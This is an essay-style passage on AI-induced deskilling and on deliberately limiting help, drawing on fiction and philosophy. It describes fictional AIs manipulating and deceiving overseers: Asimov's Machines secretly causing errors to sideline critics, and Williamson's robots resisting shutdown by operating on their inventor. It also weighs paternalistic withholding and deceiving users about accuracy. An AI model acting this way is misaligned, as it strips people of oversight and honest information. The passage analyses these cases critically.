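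The Machine came to Earth in the 1950s and made the same mistake. By the early 22nd century, nearly everyone spends the day lounging or playing games, although a few people grow food, read old books or build old machines as hobbies. One of them, Tal Mason, has just finished an aeroplane, which the Machine forbids him to fly because it is dangerous. Then food dispensers and air cars stop working all over the world. The Machine announces that it is leaving for humanity's own good. It admits that many people will die, but expects humanity to survive because the hobbyists know how to grow food.

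Most people turn to violence and even cannibalism. Mason and other self-taught people escape to an abandoned city in the north, repair some of its equipment and learn to support themselves. The recovery lasts only a few generations. Their descendants move south, where food grows wild, and begin to worship the memory of the Machine under the name "Gaht".

The Machine aims to make people competent, as in a returned task, but it does this very badly, withdrawing everything at once without warning or consent. While it was on Earth, it even discouraged some of the practice that people would later need. It could have withdrawn one service at a time, or withdrawn from one region at a time while the others sent food, and continued only when people could cope. Tutors follow the same principle when they gradually reduce their help.

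Campbell assumes that hardship restores skills that comfort has destroyed. In his story, this works only for people who have already practised those skills. Researchers could test whether this is generally true by comparing how quickly experienced and inexperienced staff recover when a system fails. Campbell also seems to think an easy life makes people decline genetically. In a sequel set three thousand years later, alien invaders breed humans for strength and intelligence to reverse the damage. The evidence on deskilling does not support this idea, and a recruit who never learned to assess claims needs training but has no genetic defect.

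The robots in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) have a similar purpose but never leave. Their instructions are "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". The humanoids take over the housework and most jobs, then forbid anything that might cause an injury, including driving, most sports and cooking with sharp knives. They drug unhappy people and operate on the brains of those who stay unhappy. Their inventor, Sledge, made their instructions impossible to change because he feared someone would use the humanoids for war. When he tries to destroy their control centre, they stop him and operate on his brain, and he wakes up happy. The main character, Underhill, ends the story with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

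People in this story lose the right to refuse help, and the limit on the humanoids comes too late to work. Measured by injuries and complaints, the humanoids are doing extremely well. Williamson assumes that safe people with nothing to do are worse off even if they say they are content. Researchers could test part of this by measuring what people can still do and how they spend their time, as well as how satisfied they say they are. But if the drugs and operations really do make people happy, measurements alone can't settle whether their lives have got worse.

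### Advice that is always good

In Scott Alexander's short story "The Whispering Earring" (2012), a magical earring gives its wearer advice that is always better than what she would have decided herself. This removes the most common reason for distrusting a machine, which is that it might be wrong. The earring first advises her on important choices, then on small ones such as what to eat, and eventually tells her which muscles to move. Wearers become successful and happy, and none regrets following its advice. But after they die, examiners find that the parts of their brains responsible for thought have wasted away.

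The earring's first words to every new wearer are "Better for you if you take me off". The device chooses this limit, but it is weak because the earring gives the warning once and then helps with whatever the wearer wants. A person imposes a further limit when a sage who hears the warning questions the earring, takes it off and has it locked away.

The story shows a gap in the usual definition of over-reliance. The wearer never over-relies in any single decision, because she could not have done better by checking the advice or deciding for herself. Yet according to the earring, she would have been better off not wearing it. A benefits officer with very good software could be in a similar position. Each answer she accepts may be sensible, but the habit of accepting them erodes her ability to do the job, and only a test without the software would reveal the loss.

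Alexander assumes that good advice weakens people as much as bad advice does. The colonoscopy studies show how hard this is to establish even for a single skill, and nobody has shown anything like the damage to the brain that he describes. His assumption that people will ignore a warning is easier to believe. In Skitka's experiment, displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction made no difference. (The next section discusses what philosophers make of a life run on perfect advice.)

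### The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict"

The last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), "The Evitable Conflict", is set in 2052, when four Machines, one for each region, plan the world economy. They recommend what to produce and where, and executives follow their recommendations because the results are good. War, famine and unemployment have almost disappeared. Engineers designed the Machines in ten stages, using each computer to help design a more complicated one, so no one can now check how they work.

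Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed some small errors. The steel industry has produced 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a food plant in China has laid off workers. In the Eastern Region, waste has risen nearly a hundredfold, from about 0.001% of output to a little under 0.1%. When Byerley asks a Machine about the steel, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

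Byerley finds that several of the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects them of ignoring the Machines' advice in order to discredit it, and plans to outlaw the Society and remove its members from responsible jobs.

Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, tells him that disobedience cannot be the cause. The Machines receive data on what every executive does, so they learn how each one departs from their advice and adjust it in advance. If the best output is 110,000 tons and a steel director always produces 10% more than the Machine recommends, the Machine recommends 100,000 and the director's disobedience brings output to the right level. If there is still a surplus, the Machine must have caused it deliberately.

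All robots in the book must follow the First Law, which forbids them to harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Calvin thinks that the Machines apply this law to humanity as a whole. In her view, economic disruption harms humanity and would most likely come from the destruction of the Machines, so they protect themselves by causing small failures that make their opponents lose influence, as gently as they can. Rama Vrasayana, who ran an iodine plant, went out of business because the Machine did not warn him that a better plant was opening in the same city, but he got a job there as an engineer.

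These errors resemble a deliberate limit, since the Machines could avoid them but choose not to. But nothing in the story suggests that they want people to become more attentive or skilled. The Eastern Region's chief official calls his job largely a sinecure. His colleague in the Tropic Region says that people there could manage without the Machine, but nobody tests this. The errors probably worsen people's dependence by removing executives who want to make their own decisions and might be useful if a Machine failed. If losing the Machines is the greatest danger to the economy, a plan to protect people would include preparing them for that loss.

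Calvin might be wrong. She admits that she is guessing, though from a lifetime's experience with robots. Her explanation is also hard to disprove, because she treats the Machine's refusal to explain itself as further support. She isn't neutral either, since she says in the previous story that she likes robots considerably better than human beings. She advises Byerley, the Machines' most important overseer, who passes for human but is probably a robot, as she later reveals she thinks.

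### Telling a benevolent limit from manipulation

Byerley can see only that results are slightly worse than they should be. The cause could be a fault in the Machines, disobedient executives, a limit meant to keep people alert, or a campaign against the Machines' opponents. He could not determine which by measuring the Machines' accuracy.

It would help to look at who suffers from the errors. A limit meant to keep people competent should affect everyone, or mainly those who need practice, so one that mostly hurt the system's critics would be suspicious. Byerley notices that critics were involved in the failures, but he concludes that the critics caused them. To decide between his explanation and Calvin's, he would need to know what the Machines had told each person.

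Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the Mexican canal, was blamed for a cave-in. He insisted that he had followed the Machine's figures exactly and that it gave different figures when officials ran the calculation again, but they did not believe him. A copy of the original answer, stored where the Machine could not change it, would have shown whether he was right. British subpostmasters had a similar problem when they disputed Horizon's figures, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records.

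Another test is whether people become more capable. If a developer claims that its system withholds answers to keep users in practice, someone can measure how well those users work without it. If after a year they are no better at working without it than people who got full answers, the limit has failed.

Secrecy is a warning sign too, though some secrecy is legitimate. Airport screeners cannot know in advance which images of weapons are planted, but they know that some are, and they learn whether each image was planted as soon as they respond. The Machines keep their whole policy secret and intend to do so forever. Calvin thinks the truth would make people unhappy and hurt their pride, and that they might resist changes that would benefit them. But people who do not know about a policy cannot object to it or point out its mistakes.

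Good intentions do not settle the question, because on Calvin's reading the Machines are both benevolent and manipulative. They do want what is best for humanity, and they get it by misleading people about the advice they receive. (Whether this could ever be justified is a question for the next section.)

Asimov also assumes that the Machines can keep predicting how people will respond to them. If the steel director discovered that the Machine set his targets low to allow for his disobedience, he might change how much he added, and the Machine would have to estimate the amount again. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues expected that exaggerating the system's confidence in their fact-checking task would stop helping once people learned to allow for it. Researchers could test this by giving people slightly biased advice over many rounds and measuring how long they take to notice. Participants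 would first consent to an experiment that might mislead them.

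## Philosophical arguments about dependence and about withholding help

The wearer of Scott Alexander's earring makes better decisions than she could have made alone, and she never regrets one. If depending on the earring harms her, something other than bad decisions must cause the harm. Philosophers have proposed several explanations. Some predict that dependent people lose abilities they will need later. Others think that making one's own choices is valuable in itself. Experiments can test only the first of these claims.

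### Plato on writing

Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, from about 370 BC, contains the best-known early argument about dependence on a tool. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth presents his invention, writing, to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who can write things down will stop practising their memory, so Theuth has invented an elixir "not of memory, but of reminding". They will also read a great deal without instruction and seem to know things they do not understand.

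Socrates adds that a text cannot answer questions, and that a good teacher fits his words to the learner. A language model can do both, so this complaint applies less to it, but Thamus's warning that people will seem to know what they do not applies at least as much. For example, the Turkish students who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 did not realise that they had done worse in the exam.

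Thamus also tells Theuth that inventors judge their own inventions poorly because they are fond of them. That is still a good reason for someone other than the developer to test how a system affects its users.

Kallel and El Louadi make the usual reply, that earlier fears about writing, printing and calculators proved exaggerated. In the theoretical paper *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), Margondai, Rader and colleagues accept this history but think AI is different because it can replace a user's judgement as well as her arithmetic. Many AI companies also profit when people use their products more. And a personalised assistant learns about its user while she gets less practice, though Margondai and colleagues concede that this does not apply to systems that remember nothing about their users.

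The point about judgement seems the strongest of these. The benefits office's software could cause deskilling even if it stored nothing about the officers and its supplier earned nothing from extra use.

### Mill on making one's own choices

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave several reasons for not simply following custom. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misinterpreted it. Their conclusions may also be sound but unsuited to the person following them. Perfect advice would remove both problems, but Mill also objected that someone who does a thing only because it is customary makes no choice, and so gets no practice in perceiving, judging or wanting what is best. He believed that these faculties, like muscles, improve only with use.

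Mill imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try court cases and say prayers. He thought replacing ordinary men and women with them would be a considerable loss, because it matters what sort of people do things as well as what gets done.

He thought it absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before, but he wanted adults to decide for themselves which lessons applied to them. On this view, the wearer could safely listen to the earring's advice as long as she kept weighing it. But she has little reason to weigh it once she knows that the earring is always right.

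The implications of Mill's argument for ordinary work are less clear. He was writing mainly about how people choose a way of life, and an officer who lets software add up incomes still makes that choice herself. Comparing judgement to a muscle may also mislead, because the skills in the studies above were specific, and choosing a career probably does not train anyone to assess a benefit claim.

Krook holds that no reward can make up for lost autonomy, and supports this with the example of the "happy slave". Defenders of American slavery claimed that enslaved people were content. Krook answers that people deprived of freedom cannot truly be happy, and cites Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass's account shows that the defenders were wrong about how enslaved people felt, but not that someone who really was happy,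 and whom nobody exploited or threatened, would be worse off for taking advice.

### Mill on the good despot

Mill applied a similar argument to whole nations in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Many people of his time said that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if the monarch were sure to be good. Mill replied that the monarch would also have to be all-seeing, but he supposed for the sake of argument that such a monarch existed. The result, he argued, would be one person of superhuman mental energy managing the affairs of a passive people.

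Mill argued that few people take the trouble to think when their thoughts can have no practical effect. A despot's subjects would still run their households, and some would study science or train as officials. Everyone else would know about public affairs only as people know about a craft whose tools they have never handled. They would also stop caring about their country, because they would have nothing to do for it. The economic model by Athey and colleagues rests on a similar idea about effort.

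Mill concluded that in a fairly advanced country a good despot does more harm than a bad one. The mild rule of the emperor Augustus, he thought, left the Romans without the spirit to resist his much harsher successor, Tiberius. This bears on any system that works well under its present owner, since people who have forgotten how to manage without it will be in a weak position if a worse owner takes over. (*Gradual Disempowerment* reaches a similar conclusion, but mainly because institutions would no longer need people's work.)

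His historical evidence is thin, consisting of a few examples from Greece and Rome and contemptuous generalisations about "Oriental" nations. The claim about effort has better support from modern research, but that research concerns people at work and does not show that whole nations decline.

### Decisions that nobody can explain

The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), argues that reliance on algorithms can make public decisions illegitimate even if it makes them more accurate. He uses "algocracy" to mean governance in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do. People might still take part in such a system. For example, a tax authority's software could look for suspects only when an official asked it to, or could make recommendations that officials were free to reject.

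Danaher thinks that a legitimate procedure must both produce good results and treat people properly. An inquiry that treated witnesses cruelly would not be legitimate just because it found out more, and neither would a respectful one that clearly led to bad decisions. He adapts an argument that the philosopher David Estlund made about rule by experts:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and we should judge procedures by their outcomes.
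2. Some people are better than others at identifying these outcomes.
3. A procedure is therefore more likely to be legitimate if those people have most of the authority.

Estlund presented the conclusion that those who best identify good outcomes should have authority as a threat to democracy. If software can identify good outcomes better than people can, the same reasoning would give authority to the software. But its decisions may be incomprehensible both to the people who must obey them and to the officials who apply them. Danaher argues that resisting such systems would sacrifice real benefits, and that accommodating them without losing human participation is hard.

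His argument does not depend on deskilling, so it would apply even on the software's first day in an office full of experienced officers. Most deliberate limits would not address it. Making officers wait 30 seconds for an answer, for example, would not help them understand it. The office would need software whose reasons its officers could explain to a claimant, even if that software were less accurate. Few citizens understand tax law either, but they can ask a lawyer to explain it, which is not possible with some systems.

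### Moral skills

Shannon Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, considers whether technology could weaken moral skills as well as technical ones. The ethicist Brian Patrick Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as losing skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. Vallor borrows the idea from debates about industrial machinery, which devalued machinists' craft skills but created new skilled jobs for engineers. She argues, using the examples of automated weapons, new media and social robots, that technology could also improve moral skills, but that market and cultural forces do not currently favour this.

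A benefits officer who has to tell a family why they must repay €10,000 may notice that a rule is cruel. If software sends the repayment letter, she may keep all her technical knowledge but lose practice at noticing such things. Vallor offers this as a hypothesis, and it would be hard to test because people disagree about the right answers to moral questions. Researchers could perhaps measure whether officers notice a morally important fact in a file, whatever they then decide.

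Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that soldiers can responsibly use systems they do not fully understand, provided the soldiers have good character, experience and well-practised judgement. A targeting system might correctly identify enemy combatants as lawful targets but miss a moral reason for not attacking them. If they are right, a system that gave soldiers less practice at moral judgement would gradually weaken the judgement they need to use it safely.

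Wood and Rebera also claim that machines lack this kind of judgement because nobody can write it down as rules. This is less convincing, because modern systems recognise faces, for example, without anyone having written the rules.

### The extended mind

Some philosophers see dependence on a good tool as an ordinary part of human thought. In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind.

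Clark and Chalmers do not make this claim about every tool. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each piece of information when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this condition is necessary.

On this view, Thamus was wrong to count only what people can remember unaided. Testing what Otto knows without his notebook would be like testing what Inga knows after a blow to the head. Likewise, switching off a benefits officer's software would show only what she can do with part of her competence missing.

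Clark applies the idea to current AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains, bodies and tools. He points to evidence that human Go players made more original moves after superhuman Go programs appeared. But he thinks people will have to learn which tools to rely on and when.

The benefits software fits the original conditions less well than Otto's notebook does. The officer did not write its answers, and the supplier can change how it works overnight. Automatic trust, which earlier sections called complacency, also lets errors through. Clark and Chalmers could reply that Inga trusts her memory automatically too, and that it is often wrong. That is a fair reply about one person, but a fault in shared software can affect every officer who uses it, whereas people's memories do not all fail in the same way on the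 same day.

### What would decide between these views

A defender of the extended mind would deny that a test with the software switched off measures the officer's competence, so such a test cannot settle the dispute. A fairer test would let all officers use the software and compare those who first learned to decide claims by hand with those who learned only with the software. It would include claims that the software got wrong and claims of a kind the software had never processed.

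If both groups did equally well, the skills that the software-only group lacked would matter little while the software was running. If the software-only group did worse, the officer and her software would be less competent together because she knew less. Shen and Tamkin's experiment hints at the second result, since the programmers who relied most on the assistant learned least about checking its work, but they were tested without the assistant.

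How often the tool is unavailable and how much notice people get also matter. Margondai and colleagues accept that people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, but in aviation or medicine even a short delay can be disastrous. A pilot may have seconds to recover a skill, while a benefits office might have weeks. The extended-mind view is therefore more plausible for the office than for the cockpit.

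Even if the tool never failed, Mill would still ask who was making the choices. Otto's notebook stores an address and helps him do what he has already decided to do, whereas the earring makes the decisions for its wearer. People who think that only happiness matters will see no loss in this, while those who think it matters to run one's own life will see a serious loss, and no measurement can settle the disagreement.

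### Switching systems off in order to learn

An institution may not know what depends on its software. The political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), thought that modern societies in general had this problem with their technology. The point of most technology, he wrote, is to have something without thinking about how it works, so it gives people "license to forget". People who rely on systems they do not understand are not free to change them. He suggested judging technologies partly by how much dependence they create.

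Winner proposed a method he called epistemological Luddism for finding out how people depend on a technology. (Epistemology is the theory of knowledge, and the Luddites were English textile workers who destroyed machinery in the 1810s.) People would agree in advance to disconnect from a technology for a time, record the habits, needs and discomforts that emerged, and then decide whether to go back to it. Winner did not want anyone to smash machines or endanger people. He expected some chaos, but thought it better than leaving the dependence hidden.

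Alfred Nordmann (2021), in *Epistemological Luddism*, quotes a 2020 interview in which Winner described a modest version. Winner's students chose a technology they depended on, did without it for a week and wrote down what happened. Nordmann likens the coronavirus pandemic to a much larger, unplanned experiment of this kind.

A benefits office could switch off its software for a day and have officers work on copies of closed claims. It might find that nobody could calculate a part-time worker's entitlement, or that the only current copy of the rules was in the code. This differs from handing a task back to staff, because the aim is to discover what is missing, and one day may be enough for that. The exercise would not show how fast skills fade, just as a student who goes without a telephone for a week learns little about how ten years of having one have changed her.

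Winner also suggested not repairing some systems when they break down, and called this by far the most significant option. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with his concern for safety, because his examples of systems that societies keep propping up include water supplies, sewers and power, and not everyone harmed by a broken sewer would have agreed to the experiment.

### Help that leaves room for people's own efforts

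In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, discusses what good help from a very powerful AI would look like. He thinks help can weaken people if it is so strong that their own choices no longer affect the result, or if they believe it is so reliable that they stop trying.

In his example, an AI predicts that a woman will earn $999,750 and wants her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250. This looks like very little help. But if she had decided not to work, the AI would have predicted that too and given her the whole million. An AI that gave her a million whatever she did would interfere less, although it gave her far more:

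| What the AI does | She does not work | She works | Difference her work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $999,750 | $999,750 |
| Makes up her income to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Gives her $1,000,000 regardless | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $999,750 |

Benefit systems create the same problem when they withdraw a pound of support for every pound a claimant earns. The example suggests that the amount of help matters less than whether a person's own efforts still count. (A gift of a million dollars could still make her stop trying, and Yudkowsky notes that some children with large trust funds do.)

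He suggests that a powerful AI might help people by giving their world better rules, stable and simple enough to plan around. People do not pray for gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know it has no exceptions. A commenter on the essay objects that better rules might have to be so complicated that following them would feel like living under an alien mind.

Some designs in earlier sections fit this advice better than others. An office could announce that its software will never assess housing costs, and officers would know that they had to do this work themselves. A tutor whose help returns whenever a learner makes mistakes is closer to the AI that tops up the woman's income. The tutor may still teach better, but a learner who understands the arrangement has less reason to try.

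In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell considers machines that decline to help. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years passing on knowledge through teaching and learning. If machines hold that knowledge, each person may reasonably decide that years of study are pointless, but humanity becomes enfeebled if everyone does. Acemoglu and colleagues later used a similar gap between individual and collective interests in their argument for accuracy caps.

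Russell compares a machine that holds back to a parent who could tie a child's shoelaces but chooses not to. He doubts that people will be treated like children forever, because they can switch the machines off, which children cannot do to their parents. He thinks the solution is mainly cultural and that people will have to value ability and independence more, though machines might help find the right balance for each person. But if people prefer to be helped, a machine designed to satisfy their preferences has no obvious reason to refuse, unless it gives weight to what they will want later or would want if they thought about it.

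### Whether withholding help is paternalistic

Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for her own good. An assistant seems to do this when it gives hints to an adult who has asked for an answer. Mill made some of the best arguments against dependence, but he also made the best-known objection to forcing people out of it. He thought adults should be free to act on their own judgement at their own risk, and that restraining them in matters that do not affect others develops nothing valuable in them, except perhaps the strength to resist.

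The best reply to the charge of paternalism is that many limits protect people other than the user. An office that makes its officers practise deciding claims themselves is protecting claimants, who are harmed by wrongful refusals. Mill's harm principle allows this. It also allows schools to withhold answers from children, since Mill thought that the young should be taught and trained.

Limits that protect shared knowledge can also be defended as a way to give people something they want but cannot get by acting alone. A person might want everyone, herself included, to keep learning, yet see no point in being the only one who does. Mill accepted similar reasoning about working hours in his *Principles of Political Economy*. If all workers would gain from a nine-hour day, but each could profit by working ten while the others worked nine, they might need a law to secure it. This reasoning justifies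 a rule only if people do want it, and a regulator should not assume that they do.

The objection remains strong where an adult uses an assistant for her own purposes and harms nobody else. She may not realise that she is losing a skill, but Mill considers similar ignorance later in *On Liberty*, where a man is about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. A bystander may pull him back if there is no time to warn him, but if the danger is uncertain, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. Losing a skill is slow and uncertain, so there is time for a warning. A developer could offer her an occasional test without the assistant, show her the result and let her choose whether to get hints.

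### Whether a limit may deceive people

A developer could lower a system's accuracy, or exaggerate its confidence, without telling users. Users could then neither agree nor object to the limit, and they would lose information they need to decide when to rely on the system.

The argument for deception is that it might work. In the toy example from the section on lowering accuracy, an officer checks more when she thinks the system makes more errors. The table uses the same formula but separates the system's real accuracy from what she believes:

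| Real accuracy | Accuracy she believes | Errors left per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 60 |
| 80% | 80% | 40 |
| 80% | 90% | 120 |
| 98% | 98% | about 18 |
| 98% | 80% | 4 |

Secretly lowering the accuracy from 90% to 80% doubles the errors, because the officer does not know to check more. In this example at least, a hidden reduction is self-defeating as well as dishonest. Lying about a good system works much better. If she believes a 98% accurate system is only 80% accurate, she leaves four errors.

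But the lie makes her spend 0.32 units of effort per claim for a benefit to her of 0.064. It would also be hard to keep up, because she would expect to find 160 errors in 1,000 claims and would find only 16. The example also leaves out the correct decisions that a suspicious officer would overturn. Yudkowsky rejects this kind of lie even if a superintelligent AI could keep it up, because people want to actually run their own lives, not just believe that they do.

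Immanuel Kant wrote in 1795 that a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could not work if it were made public. Planting images of weapons in airport screening passes this test, because screeners know about it and it still works. Exaggerating a system's confidence fails, because users who knew about it would adjust for it. The Machines in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" also fail, because their policy depends on nobody finding out. A defender could say that the Machines prevent war and famine, which might outweigh a great deal of dishonesty, but a benefits office cannot make that defense.

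### Whether third parties should bear the errors

When an office returns live claims to its officers for practice, the officers wrongly decide some claims that the software would have got right. The claimants did not agree to this, and many will never claim again, so they may gain nothing from the officers' skill. The same problem arises when a hospital switches off its polyp detector one day a week. If losing the system explains the later results of less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, about three in every hundred patients seen by such doctors that day would leave with a polyp that the system would have helped to find. The experienced doctors did no better with the system, so the risk would fall mainly on patients of the doctors who most need practice.

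The best reply draws on medical training. Every experienced surgeon once operated as a beginner, so patients today benefit from risks that earlier patients took. A claimant could accept a similar arrangement for her own sake if she did not know when she would need to claim. In the earlier example of returned claims, practice raises her risk of a wrong decision by 0.25 percentage points in an ordinary month and lowers it by 20 points in an outage. She therefore gains if outages are frequent enough for practice to reduce the office's total errors.

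This reasoning works only if everyone shares the risk. In his essay *The Learning Curve* (2002), the surgeon Atul Gawande describes choosing a senior specialist over a trainee for his son's heart condition. He recognised that doctors' families can make this choice more easily than others, and suggested that if not everyone can have it, perhaps nobody should. An office that returned claims only from people unlikely to appeal would treat them unfairly, even if it made fewer errors overall. Choosing claims by lot would be fairer.

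The office must also have no safer way to give officers the same practice. It could hardly justify exposing claimants to errors just to avoid the work of using closed claims or checking officers' answers against the software's. Lowering the software's accuracy is harder to defend on this ground than returning tasks to officers, because it adds new errors to every officer's work and relies on her to catch them. For interviews and other skills that staff can practise only with real people, the office should tell claimants, supervise the officer and correct mistakes quickly.

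### Open and hidden limits, chosen and imposed limits

These objections do not apply equally to every limit. Much depends on whether people know about it and whether they chose it:

| | People know about the limit | People do not know the whole of it |
|---|---|---|
| They chose it | A student turns on a learning mode | Officers ask for planted errors without knowing which files contain them |
| Someone else imposed it | A law requires human review | A developer secretly makes answers worse |

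A limit that people openly choose for themselves is neither paternalistic nor deceptive, though it can still harm others, for example if a doctor practises on patients without the system's help. People who might drop the limit when they get stuck could commit to it in advance, for example by choosing a learning mode that they cannot leave until they have finished the problem.

An imposed limit lasts longer, but somebody else controls it. Mill considered a despot who allows a free press and local self-government while keeping absolute power in reserve. He thought the people would become more capable, but the despot could take back their freedom at any time. They would also form their own opinions, and the despot would have to yield to those opinions or suppress them. A machine that held back for people's benefit would put them in much the same position if only the machine could decide when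 to stop holding back. It would also raise Danaher's problem again, since people would be living under a rule they had no part in making and might not understand.

A law that people can debate and repeal is different, even for those who voted against it. Officers could have a similar say over limits at work if they and their employer agreed on how many claims to decide by hand and reviewed the number each year.

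Mill accepted absolute power in an extreme emergency, but only temporarily and only if the ruler used it to remove whatever kept the people from governing themselves. An employer or government that limits an automated system could meet a similar standard by stating which skill the limit is meant to protect, testing whether it does so, and dropping the limit if it does not.
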